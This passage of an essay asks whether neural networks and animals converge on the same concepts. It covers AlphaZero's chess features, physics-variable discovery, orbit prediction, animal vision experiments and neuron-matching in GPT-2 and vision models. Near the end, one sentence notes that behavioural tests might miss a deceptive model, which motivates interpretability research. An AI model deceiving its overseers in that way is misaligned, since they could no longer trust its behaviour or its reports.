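A probe's errors can also be informative. When McGrath and colleagues examined the worst predictions of Stockfish's score, they found 12 positions that the probe judged much better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. They think this comes from a difference in how the two programs search. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange of queens, so its network has to anticipate the next capture. Stockfish searches further during exchanges, so its formula for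 evaluating a position doesn't need to. If this is right, the two programs need different features for the same game, and the AlphaZero network's anticipation of captures is contingent on how the program searches.

### Different openings from different random starts

Repeated training runs show which parts of AlphaZero's chess the game leaves open. In one of the oldest openings, the Ruy Lopez, Black's two main replies are a knight move and a pawn move. Many experts today consider them equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starts and recorded the probabilities its network gave to each reply:

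| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Every run ended with a strong preference, but two favoured the knight and two the pawn. Since the rules, the goal and the architecture were the same, the preference must come from chance events in training. The human concepts developed much more consistently. We would expect this if mastering chess requires some grasp of material but not a choice between two equally good moves.

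AlphaZero and people also took different paths to mastery. AlphaZero began by treating all 20 possible first moves alike, then narrowed its choices to the equivalent of about seven equally common moves. In recorded human games from before 1800, nearly everyone opened by advancing the king's pawn, but by the end of the twentieth century, top-level play had broadened to the equivalent of nearly four equally common moves. Some of this contrast comes from the data, because AlphaZero's training deliberately includes random moves and its record begins with its games as a beginner, while the human records mostly come from fairly strong players.

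### A search for concepts outside human play

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; revised version in *PNAS*, 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations and leads to a plan, meaning a deliberate sequence of moves.

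From a given position, AlphaZero's search explores many lines of play. Schut and colleagues compared the line it preferred with a worse one. Let z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ be the network's activations after t moves of the better and the worse line. They then looked for the vector v that

minimises Σᵢ|vᵢ| subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

The product v·z is the sum of the activations, weighted by the entries of v. The condition requires this sum to be at least as high throughout the better line as in the worse one. Minimising the absolute values of the weights sets most of them to zero, so the vector is sparse. For plans that avoid something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. The optimisation problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall.

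In an invented example with three neurons and two moves, the better line gives the activations (3, 1, 2) and then (4, 1, 2), and the worse line gives (1, 1, 2) and then (2, 3, 2). A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition trivially, so we require a gap of at least 1. The differences between the lines are (2, 0, 0) and (2, −2, 0). The first difference requires 2v₁ ≥ 1, so v₁ must be at least 0.5. The vector (0.5, 0, 0) meets both requirements, and no vector with a smaller sum of absolute values does. Whatever the first neuron responds to is therefore a candidate for the reason behind the plan. Schut and colleagues used many worse lines for each position, branching off at different moves, to make accidental solutions less likely.

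The search for advanced concepts started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, so its expected score against the other was about 61%. Most of the vectors found this way still represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, and two tests removed them.

The first test was whether the concept could be taught to another network. For each vector, Schut and colleagues collected positions in which AlphaZero's preferred plan fitted the vector. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on the concept's positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's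 games. In some cases, 50 passes through a small set of examples had the same effect as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

The novelty test compared grandmasters' games with AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, and those from human games 7,857. They then tested how well each concept vector could be built from the k main directions of either set:

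novelty = (squared error with human directions) − (squared error with AlphaZero's directions)

Suppose the concept is (1, 0, 2), the main directions in human games are the first and second neurons, and those in AlphaZero's games are the first and third. The closest vector the human directions can form is (1, 0, 0), with a squared error of 2² = 4. AlphaZero's directions reproduce the concept exactly, so the concept's novelty is 4. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reproduced it with less error for every k they tried. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both tests.

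The novelty test measures differences between games, which don't fully reflect what people know. A concept could pass because the positions that call for it seldom arise in human games, even if any grandmaster would understand it immediately. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty in chess is partly subjective, since any new idea can be described as a variation on old ones.

### The queen move to c1

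In one of their examples, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king on f8. Chess players number the rows 1 to 8 from White's side and letter the columns a to h, so the king is on Black's back row, in the half of the board called the kingside. Most players would continue the attack with Rxh5, capturing on h5 with a rook. That choice follows from the goal of the game, since White's strongest pieces are in place and Black's king is exposed.

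AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, retreating the queen to White's back row, on the other half of the board, so that White can regroup the pieces there. The move takes pressure off the black king, and the slow regrouping gives Black time to improve the position or prepare a defence, but Schut and colleagues say this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

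People also retreat queens and regroup pieces, as in each part of this plan, but AlphaZero is unusual in doing so when an attack seems to be within reach. In a similar example, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreats to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but Black's pawn is now on h6, which weakens the king's defences. A few moves later White can give up the queen, worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together. White stands better after this sacrifice because the pawn is on h6, and would otherwise be lost.

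Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn early which concepts matter in which kinds of position, and that AlphaZero has formed these associations on its own. That explanation fits both examples. The new concepts may therefore be mostly new combinations of known ones, with a different sense of when to use them.

### Teaching four grandmasters

To see whether people could learn the concepts, Schut and colleagues worked with four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, without explanations or labels, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

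| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Reported gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 |

The figures for the fourth player are slightly inconsistent, because 7 out of 15 would be a gain of 9 points. The 2023 version gives a final score of 44%, which corresponds to 7 out of 16 and a gain of 6 points.

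All four players improved, though the fourth by only one puzzle, and together they went from 13 correct answers to 24. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, fell for two and stayed the same for three. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes with this average and this pattern of rises and falls have a standard error of at least 0.32 across the 13 concepts.

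A larger problem is that the study had no comparison group. No grandmaster studied solutions unrelated to the concepts, so the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but think it less likely with players who routinely search for hidden ideas. The puzzles used before and after training also differed, perhaps in difficulty. Each player received different concepts, so the results can't separate how easy a concept was to learn from how quickly the player learned. The score also measures agreement with AlphaZero, not success in games. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. The grandmasters' comments add a little to its evidence, since the players called some of the ideas "not natural" and hard to spot even after seeing the solutions.

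AlphaZero is also a limited stand-in for an alien. It plays by our rules and for the same goal, so it differs from a human player mainly in experience. Its engineers gave it the position with a separate layer for each kind of piece, so it didn't have to discover the different kinds itself. Its grasp of material is good evidence that any strong chess player would arrive at something similar, but not that learners that have never encountered chess would. To find out whether the novel concepts are fundamental for players of AlphaZero's strength, researchers would have to look for the same concepts in other equally strong engines.

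### Variables recovered from video

People invented the rules of chess, but not the laws of motion. In *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained networks on videos of moving objects, including a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. Each network received two successive frames and predicted the next two, with all the information passing through a narrow layer in between. Chen and colleagues then estimated how many independent variables that layer needed and trained another network to compress the information into that many variables.

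Physics textbooks describe a double pendulum with four variables: the angles of the two arms and the speeds at which these angles change. Chen and colleagues estimated the number of variables at about 4.7, which is close. But only two of the variables their network recovered roughly matched the angles, and they could not match the others to speeds, energies or any other quantity they tried. When they restarted the training, the network recovered the same number of variables, but not the same ones.

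A single pendulum shows why the number of variables is more stable than the choice of variables. Suppose one learner uses the pendulum's angle, θ, and the rate at which the angle changes, ω. For small swings, and with a suitable unit of time, θ changes at the rate ω and ω changes at the rate −θ. Suppose another learner uses a = θ + ω and b = θ − ω. Then a changes at the rate ω − θ = −b, and b changes at the rate ω + θ = a. The second learner's laws are just as simple and its predictions just as good. But both learners need two variables, because a pendulum at a given angle may be swinging either way.

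For large swings, the angle θ and speed ω give simpler laws than a and b. The speed changes at the rate −sin θ, while a changes at the rate (a − b)/2 − sin((a + b)/2). A preference for simple laws would therefore favour the angle. Chen and colleagues trained their networks to predict pictures and did not reward them for simple laws, so nothing favoured the textbook variables. As with the uniqueness theorems, the data determine the hidden variables only under further assumptions.

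### Orbits without the force law

A network may also predict a physical system well without the concept physicists use to explain it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits of planets, and it learned to predict their positions accurately. They then trained it further on a few examples to predict the force on a planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network had organised its knowledge of orbits around this law, those examples should have been enough for it to predict the force correctly, but they were not.

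The network predicted the wrong forces. When Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that fitted these forces, they got a complicated expression that looked little like Newton's law, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. The network seems to have learned many local rules for continuing an orbit instead of one law for all orbits.

For example, a planet on a circular orbit, observed six times per revolution, might have horizontal positions of 2, 1, −1, −2, −1 and 1, which then repeat. Each position equals the previous one minus the one before that, so 1 − 2 = −1, and −1 − 1 = −2. This rule predicts the orbit perfectly and contains no masses, distances or forces. For a planet with a different period, we multiply the previous position by a different number before subtracting, and we can work out that number from the last few observations.

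Newton's law of gravity also relates different orbits to each other. For example, a planet four times as far from the same star as another planet takes eight times as long to go around it. A network can predict a planet's next position without this relation if its input shows how fast the planet moves. The orbit of a planet much lighter than its star also depends very little on the planet's own mass, although the force on the planet is proportional to that mass. Orbits alone are therefore poor evidence for parts of the law.

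Similarly, a network could have Park's map of cities and still fail to use it for new places. Vafa and colleagues tested what the network could readily reuse, so it may still represent force in some form. Their result does show that accurate prediction is weak evidence for a shared concept. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicted that learners would diverge from people more in physics than in recognising everyday things. The orbit network fits this prediction only in part, because it made accurate predictions without a human concept but did not learn a better one.

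### Models of matter

Networks that predict the properties of molecules and materials take very different inputs. Some represent a molecule as a string of letters, others as a graph of atoms and bonds, and others as the positions of atoms in space. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared nearly sixty such models, including models of proteins, and found that their representations were highly aligned across many chemical systems. Among models that predict the energies and forces of atomic structures, those that performed better also had more similar representations.

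This resembles Huh and colleagues' claim about images and text, with the advantage that the molecular data had no human-written captions. The same caution about null baselines applies. But Edamadaka and colleagues also found that models can be alike either because they have learned the same thing or because none of them has learned much. On structures like those in the training data, the good models had similar representations, while the weak ones differed from one another. On very unfamiliar structures, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that present models do not yet capture a truly universal structure.

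People also influenced these models by choosing which molecules to include, and the inputs usually identify each atom's chemical element. The models are therefore given the periodic table, just as AlphaZero was given the kinds of piece.

### Why material was recovered and force was not

AlphaZero and the orbit network both learned from large amounts of data without human examples, and both became good at their tasks, but only AlphaZero recovered the high-level variable that people use. This is probably because the tasks required different things. AlphaZero has to judge who is winning in positions it has never seen, and the total value of the pieces is useful in almost all of them. The orbit network could always continue a curve whose beginning it had just seen.

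The form of a learned variable depends on the network's inputs and the outputs it is trained to produce. In chess, the input lists the pieces by kind, so a sum with one weight per kind is easy to compute, and the conventional piece values are the weights that best predict results. In the pendulum videos, neither the input nor the output singles out angles or speeds, so the network could mix them. The models of atomic structures learn forces because researchers supply the correct forces during training.

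One could train the orbit network on tasks that a rule for continuing curves cannot solve, such as predicting the path of a spacecraft released at rest between two stars, or working out a star's mass from one planet's orbit and using it to predict another planet's period. Park's networks became more alike when they learned several tasks, and something like Newton's law would be more useful to a network trained on these. The network might still express the law in different variables, as the nineteenth-century physicists did when they defined mass in terms of length and time.

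## Animals that evolved or grew up in different visual worlds

People designed every network discussed so far and chose its inputs, whereas animal visual systems evolved over hundreds of millions of years, in air and under water, with eyes that differ in structure and in the kinds of light they detect. Researchers can therefore compare species with different evolutionary histories. They can also raise young animals in artificial surroundings, the closest biological equivalent of changing a network's training images, and so compare members of one species with different upbringings.

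### Edge detectors in distant species

A cell is tuned to orientation if it responds strongly to an edge or bar at one angle and weakly at others. Jan, in *Neuroscience and Natural Abstractions*, cites studies that found such cells in fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques. *Neural Mechanisms Generating Orientation Selectivity in the Retina* reports these cells in the retinas of zebrafish larvae four days after fertilisation. Larvae that young have had little time to learn from experience, so evolution probably supplies much of the tuning.

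Orientation tuning varies less across species than the arrangement of the tuned cells. In the primary visual cortex of some mammals, cells with different preferred angles sit around a central point like the spokes of a wheel, an arrangement called a pinwheel. Other species have orientation-tuned cells but no pinwheels. Jan notes that such details depend on anatomy, ancestry and way of life. Flies may also have an ordered arrangement, since *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026) reports one in a model based on the fly's wiring diagram.

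Pigeons, turtles and macaques may not be independent cases. All three are vertebrates and inherited their eyes from a common ancestor, so they may have inherited edge-tuned cells as well. If so, these cells evolved only once in vertebrates, and recordings from more vertebrates would not add a second case.

Weisman and Spetch, in *Determining When Birds Perceive Correspondence Between Pictures and Objects*, see birds and mammals as more independent. They conclude that vision developed separately in the two classes, because the lineages split some 300 million years ago and mammals lost most of the visual characteristics that birds share with reptiles. But much of their evidence concerns colour, and it does not show that either lineage lost its edge-tuned cells and evolved them again. Even if the cells were inherited, their persistence in several lineages is still some evidence, though weak,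 that edges are worth detecting, because traits that bring no benefit tend to decay, as eyes have in cave fish.

Flies are a better second case. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived more than 500 million years ago and did not have vision, according to The Transmitter's *Cephalopods, vision's next frontier*. Flies are on the octopus's side of that split, so this is also the last ancestor they share with us. Edge-tuned cells in flies and vertebrates therefore probably evolved separately, in eyes that work quite differently.

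### What octopus cells respond to

Only three groups of animals regularly use vision to detect objects: vertebrates, arthropods such as insects, and cephalopods such as octopuses. Researchers have found edge-tuned cells in the first two, so octopuses could be a third independent case. The octopus eye resembles ours, but its light-sensitive cells send signals straight to the optic lobe of the brain. In vertebrates, several layers of cells in the retina process the signals before they leave the eye.

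For decades, nobody could record from single cells in the optic lobe because the cells are tiny and tightly packed. Judit Pungor, Cristopher Niell and their colleagues at the University of Oregon published the first recordings in 2023. They placed an isolated eye and brain in cold salt water and injected a dye that glows when cells are active. Then they showed the eye black-and-white films of flashing squares, moving dots and sweeping bars.

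Some cells responded when the light increased and others when it decreased, as in vertebrates. Cells that respond to neighbouring parts of the scene also sit next to each other, so the optic lobe contains a map of what the eye sees. The responses changed with depth, which shows that each stage transforms the picture. Most of the cells that responded to darkening were in the deeper layers, and the cells there that responded to brightening had a stronger preference for small stimuli.

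A cell can prefer small stimuli without being an edge detector. Suppose a cell sums the brightness at nine points, with a weight of +8 on the central point and −1 on each of the eight points around it. A spot of brightness 1 that covers only the central point gives 8, while one that covers all nine points gives 8 − 8 = 0. This cell prefers small spots but has no preferred angle, since a quarter turn leaves its weights unchanged.

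The recordings did not establish whether any octopus cells are tuned to orientation. When The Transmitter described the work, the team had only recently obtained data clean enough to analyse cell by cell, and Niell mentioned "interesting types of selectivity" without saying which. The University of Oregon's *What the alien brain of an octopus teaches us* (June 2026) says only that the octopus may use some of the same image-processing algorithms as other animals.

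If the theory of edge detectors is right, an octopus should have cells tuned to edges, because it has a large brain and lives among rocks and prey with sharp outlines. If a thorough search found none, one of the theory's premises would need revision. The cells could also respond to edges that people can't see. Octopuses are probably colour-blind, but they can detect polarisation, the angle at which light waves vibrate. Two surfaces that look equally bright to us may differ in polarisation, and an octopus could have a detector for the boundary between them.

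### High-low frequency detectors in mice

Neuroscientists knew about edge-tuned cells long before anyone found edge detectors in a trained network. But Olah and colleagues described high-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine texture borders a smooth area, in artificial networks first. Researchers later found cells with a similar preference in the primary visual cortex of mice.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026, first released in 2023) found them without setting out to look for them. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* examines which changes to an image leave a cell's response intact, without deciding in advance what those changes might be. The team showed mice 5,100 photographs from ImageNet while recording from thousands of cells, then trained an artificial network to predict each cell's response to any image. They used this model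 to generate the image predicted to excite each cell most, along with 20 others that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping the predicted response at 85% or more of the maximum.

The next day, they showed the images to the same cells in the same mice. On average, the varied images produced 75% of the response that the most exciting image did. Images altered in random directions excited the cells much less, even though they were closer to the most exciting image pixel by pixel. The cells therefore tolerate the specific changes found with the model.

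For many cells, the varied images had one part that always showed the same pattern and another that could show almost any section of a particular texture. Ding and colleagues tested this by combining the fixed part with random sections of the texture. The combined images produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, while images made of texture alone produced 31%. In 77% of the cells, the changing part contained finer detail than the fixed part.

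To find out whether such cells respond to the boundaries of objects, Ding and colleagues took photographs of birds whose outlines people had marked, and replaced both bird and background with stripes of various widths and angles. They ran this test on the model, using 1,200 cells. Almost all of the cells (99.1%) responded most to an image that contained a boundary:

| Difference between the two sides of the boundary | Share of cells that preferred it |
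|---|---|
| Width of the stripes only | 39.2% |
| Angle of the stripes only | 21.6% |
| Both | 38.3% |

Most simulated classical edge-detecting cells preferred an image with a single set of stripes and no boundary, so the method does not automatically produce this result.

This is fairly strong evidence that something like a high-low frequency detector exists outside artificial networks. The search did not assume the feature existed, and tests on living cells confirmed its two-part structure. The mice had also grown up in laboratory cages, where they would have seen little of what ImageNet shows. The evidence that the cells prefer boundaries is weaker, because it comes from the model and not directly from the animals.

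The mouse cells also match the artificial detectors only partially. The fixed part of a mouse cell's preferred image has to show a specific pattern, whereas the artificial detectors respond to smooth areas more generally. In natural images, the fineness of detail in each part was only weakly related to the predicted response, with typical correlations of −0.14 for the fixed part and 0.09 for the other. Researchers could test the match directly by generating varied images for the InceptionV1 detectors with the same method and comparing them with the mouse cells' images. Because mice are vertebrates, the finding does not show whether the feature evolved more than once in animals.

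### Kittens raised among stripes

Rearing experiments can partly separate what an animal inherits from what it learns, which comparisons between species can't do. In 1970, Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper created something close to the imaginary world in the discussion of edge detectors that contained only vertical stripes. They kept kittens in the dark except for several hours a day, which each kitten spent inside a tall cylinder with either vertical or horizontal stripes. A wide collar kept each kitten from seeing its own body. When they later recorded from the kittens' primary visual cortex, they found many cells tuned to angles near that of the stripes the kitten had seen, but virtually none tuned to the perpendicular angle.

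In 1975 Michael Stryker and Helen Sherk repeated this experiment with stricter procedures for sampling cells and keeping the observers objective, and could not reproduce the result. If correct in full, the result would mean that the angles a cat's edge detectors cover depend on the world in which it grew up. Stryker and Sherk did find an effect in kittens that wore goggles with stripes inside. One possible reason for the difference is that a kitten in a cylinder can tilt its head, which makes vertical stripes fall on the retina at a slant, whereas stripes in goggles turn with the head.

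In 1999, Frank Sengpiel and colleagues studied kittens raised among stripes of one orientation, imaging whole areas of cortex instead of sampling single cells. The kittens still had cells for every orientation, but up to twice as much of the cortex responded to the orientation they had seen as to the perpendicular one.

Unlike a network that starts with random weights, a kitten therefore inherits detectors for angles it has never seen, and experience changes how many it has of each kind. The inherited detectors may themselves reflect the visual world, since the kitten's ancestors lived among contours at every angle. None of these experiments removed edges altogether, so they don't show whether a cat would have edge detectors in a world without sharp boundaries.

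### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Macaques have areas in the inferior temporal cortex that respond more strongly to faces than to other things. In 2017, Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported what happens to these areas in monkeys that grow up without seeing faces. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, the researchers raised the monkeys from birth wearing masks that hid their own faces but not their bodies and hands. Room dividers kept the monkeys from seeing others in the colony, though they could still hear and smell them.

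After a year, fMRI scans showed no face areas in these monkeys. Areas for hands, bodies and scenes had developed in their usual places, so a general failure of visual development can't explain the absence of face areas. Even after the monkeys began seeing faces, their face areas never became as strong as those of other monkeys. Normally raised macaques also lack face areas at birth, but they have far more opportunity to develop them. For example, the four infants in *Development of the macaque face-patch system* spent their first months with their mothers in a room with other monkeys.

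This is good evidence that a macaque's face areas depend on its visual world. The other areas appeared in their usual places, which suggests that inheritance still determines much of the brain's layout. The experiment does not show whether the monkeys had scattered cells that respond to faces, because fMRI measures the combined activity of many cells. The monkeys may also have been able to tell a face from a hand without face areas.

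Other findings point to a larger role for inheritance. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) cites reports that adults blind from birth have brain areas for faces, that infant primates prefer to look at face-like objects, and that some cells in infant animals already respond selectively to faces. The report on blind adults suggests that a face area can develop without seeing faces, though experience may still play a part, since blind people can learn about faces by touch.

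### Face units without any training

Baek and colleagues proposed that a weak preference for faces can arise without experience or a specific inherited design. They gave AlexNet random weights and showed it greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. The last convolutional layer has 43,264 units if each position in the image counts separately. On average, about 250 of these responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures.

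Chance alone cannot account for this, because it would produce only about 43 false positives among so many units at the threshold used, and the face units also preferred faces in new sets of pictures. These units responded less to scrambled faces, so they were not just reacting to an eye or a patch of skin. They were rare in the first two layers and became more common in later ones.

A simplified example shows how random weights can favour faces. Suppose a strip across the eyes has brightness 2, 9 and 2, because the bridge of the nose is lighter than the eyes. A unit that happens to have the weights −1, +1 and −1 gives −2 + 9 − 2 = 5 for this strip. For a uniform strip of 5s, the sum is −5, and the unit outputs 0 because it replaces negative sums with 0. All faces seen from the front share this layout, so the unit responds to most of them. Chairs photographed from many sides have no such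 common pattern, so no choice of weights on these three points would favour them all.

Faces may be easy to detect because their layout is simple and constant, and Baek and colleagues' results support this explanation. In one untrained network, 465 units preferred faces, but 772 preferred horns. Among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, 39 had units that preferred them, and classes whose pictures produced more similar activations tended to have more such units. The explanation would apply equally to any alien object with a simple, constant layout, including one that no animal on Earth has seen.

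Training affected the face units much as rearing affected the monkeys. After Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet on images without recognisable faces, the remaining face units were less selective, and the network was worse at detecting faces than before training. Training on images with many added faces made the units more selective and the network better at detection, although the number of face units fell. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, also trained AlexNet without faces. Their network still developed a group of face-selective units and could categorise faces and tell them apart without significant deficits, but the group was less specific to faces than in a normally trained network. The results differ on how much a lack of faces harms performance, but in both studies experience with faces made the units more selective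 for them.

A unit can respond more strongly to faces than to other images without representing the concept of a face. *Challenging the Classical View* tested whether an untrained network's activations could be used to recognise facial expressions and identities. The researchers trained a final layer on two views of each face and tested it on a third. It was right about 16% of the time for expressions, which is close to chance, and between 6% and 14% for identities. The untrained network was not AlexNet, but the result suggests that random weights can provide a rough face detector without much that other tasks could reuse. The findings on untrained units and deprived monkeys are therefore compatible. Both a network and a young brain might start with slight biases towards certain layouts, and experience would determine which of these biases develop into something more useful.

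### Pigeons that sort pictures of fish

Researchers can also add something to an animal's visual world that its species has no use for, instead of taking something away. The method goes back to a 1964 experiment, described by Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in which pigeons learned to peck a key only when a picture contained people. The pigeons did this regardless of the people's clothing, number or position. In 1980, Herrnstein and de Villiers reported that pigeons could also sort underwater photographs by whether they showed fish.

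Herrnstein and de Villiers pointed out that pigeons encounter people and trees but not fish, and questioned how recently the birds' ancestors had encountered any. If pigeons can still learn to recognize fish in photographs, a general ability to find regularities in pictures would be enough, and neither evolution nor upbringing needs to have prepared them for fish in particular. This supports the idea that different learners can arrive at the same categories. But the pigeons did not discover this category on their own, because people took the photographs, decided which ones counted as fish, and rewarded the birds for agreeing.

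The pigeons sorted the pictures well, but it is less clear what they learned. A bird that had only memorised the training pictures would do no better than chance on new ones, and pigeons have beaten chance on new pictures from many categories, including fish. This rules out pure memorisation, but the birds could still have used a simple visual cue. If most of the fish pictures contained a smooth, closed outline with a dark spot near one end, a pigeon could peck at outlines with spots and be right about most new pictures too. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) think pigeons probably reduce complicated picture categories to a few visual features.

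For example, according to Weisman and Spetch, pigeons that learned to tell computer models of male and female faces apart used surface texture, not shape. The birds may not have seen the pictures as faces. Weisman and Spetch make the same objection to the fish experiment, since Herrnstein and de Villiers had no evidence that the pigeons would treat a photograph of a fish like a real fish.

Pictures can also make birds seem less able than they are. In one experiment, only one of six pigeons learned to tell two individual pigeons apart using ten photographs of each, although pigeons readily distinguish live individuals. A pigeon's success or failure with photographs therefore doesn't reliably show what it can recognise in the world.

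A concept, as used here, must be reusable across situations and tasks, so a single sorting task cannot show that pigeons have one. The evidence would be stronger if pigeons trained on photographs also picked out live fish or silhouettes, or used the distinction to solve a different problem without relearning it. Without such tests, the fish experiment shows only that pigeons have, or can quickly learn, some feature that separates these pictures, which is about as much as a successful linear probe shows about a network.

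Another problem with photographs is that their colours are designed for human eyes. Birds have at least four types of colour-sensitive cone, while people have three, and birds can see ultraviolet light. Weisman and Spetch describe a case in which biologists overlooked this. People had classified about 69% of songbirds and their relatives as species in which males and females look the same. A later study measured the ultraviolet light reflected by the feathers of 139 of these species and used a model of bird vision to estimate what birds would see. The model predicted that the sexes would look different to a bird in over 90% of them.

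### One planet

The animals in these comparisons differ in ancestry, eyes and upbringing, but they all live in the same physical world. Sunlight reaches both the octopus and the macaque, opaque solids block light in water as in air, and gravity gives most places on land a horizon and many upright objects. If edge detectors evolved separately in flies and vertebrates, both responded to boundaries produced by the same physics. Separate evolution would make shared ancestry a less likely explanation for the similarity, but the shared world could still explain it.

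These animals' learning machinery also varies less than their bodies do. Flies, octopuses and mammals all process images with nerve cells that combine signals from other cells, and their common ancestor probably had such cells even though it had no vision. Visual systems that evolved separately may therefore resemble each other partly because they are built from the same kind of component.

Animals have also influenced one another's visual worlds. A cuttlefish blends into the seabed because predators and prey would otherwise pick out its shape. Over many generations, the eyes of some species have helped determine what others look like. Macaques, people and birds inherited the arrangement of two eyes and a mouth on a head from a common ancestor. An animal that grows up among these species will see many such faces, but that isn't evidence of how common they would be on a planet where life had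 a different origin.

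## What the distinction means for the search for universal concepts

Explaining one network's features takes a lot of work, so researchers would like the results to carry over to other networks. Olah and colleagues imagined a periodic table of visual features for this purpose. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, suggest that if universality largely holds, researchers could automatically consult such a table when interpreting a new model. If it does not, they think it makes more sense to develop automated methods than to study the details of single networks by hand.

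Researchers also hope to make advanced AI systems safer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen. For example, behavioural tests might not reveal that a model is deceptive. Looking inside the model could help, but only if people can understand the concepts it uses.

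A catalogue of features can be useful even if the features are contingent. If every new vision model learns from photographs that people took, an entry for dogs will be useful for all of them. The catalogue would be less reliable for models that learn from cell images, molecules or games they play against themselves.

The hope of understanding advanced systems depends on finding concepts that are fundamental for a class of learners that includes both people and the system, because such systems may learn much of what they know from their own experience instead of from human data. A concept that every sufficiently strong system needs could still be foreign to people, as the idea behind AlphaZero's queen retreat may be. People would then have to learn it, as the four grandmasters tried to do.

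### Matching neurons in GPT-2

Early searches for shared features worked by matching single neurons across models. Gurnee and colleagues compared five versions of the early language model GPT-2 that had the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text through the models. For each neuron in the first model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations.

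The best match among so many neurons will always look fairly good. Gurnee and colleagues therefore created a null baseline by replacing the neurons in each layer of the other models with random mixtures of those neurons and searching again. They called a neuron universal if its average best correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5. For example, a neuron with best correlations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 averages 0.85. If the baseline is 0.25, the difference is 0.6 and the neuron counts as universal.

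In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed this test, compared with about 4.2% in the small version. Most of the universal neurons had a clear meaning. Some responded to a particular letter, one to medical text, and one to any token that follows a comma.

These percentages are a poor measure of how many features the models share. Suppose one network has a separate neuron for each of four unrelated features, while another has four neurons that each mix all four features equally, with different signs. Every neuron in the second network then has a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 with every neuron in the first. None would pass the test, although a linear probe could read out all four features perfectly from the second network.

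### One dictionary for three vision models

Sparse autoencoders can find features that are spread over many neurons. The encoder turns a network's activations into a long list of feature values, mostly zeros, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from that list. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one autoencoder on three vision models at once. DINOv2 had learned from images alone, SigLIP from images with text, and a vision transformer (ViT) from ImageNet labels.

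Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but all three shared one list of 6,144 features. At every training step, Thasarathan and colleagues picked a model at random, encoded its activations, and used the resulting feature values to rebuild the activations of all three models. A feature helps most with this if it stands for something that all three models represent.

A list computed from one model accounted for 59–77% of the variation in that model's activations and 25–45% of the variation in another model's. More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three models, though not always for the same parts of the same pictures. For the 100 most important features, 50–80% of the activations in one model coincided with activations in both of the others. The shared features included curves, the colour yellow, bolts and dog faces. Only DINOv2 had features for lines that converge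 in the distance, which Thasarathan and colleagues attribute to its training to match different views of an image.

They also trained a separate autoencoder on each model and looked for the joint features there. They compared features by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Counting a cosine above 0.5 as a match, they found 23% of the joint features in SigLIP's own autoencoder, 26% in DINOv2's and 38% in the ViT's. Random directions produced no matches.

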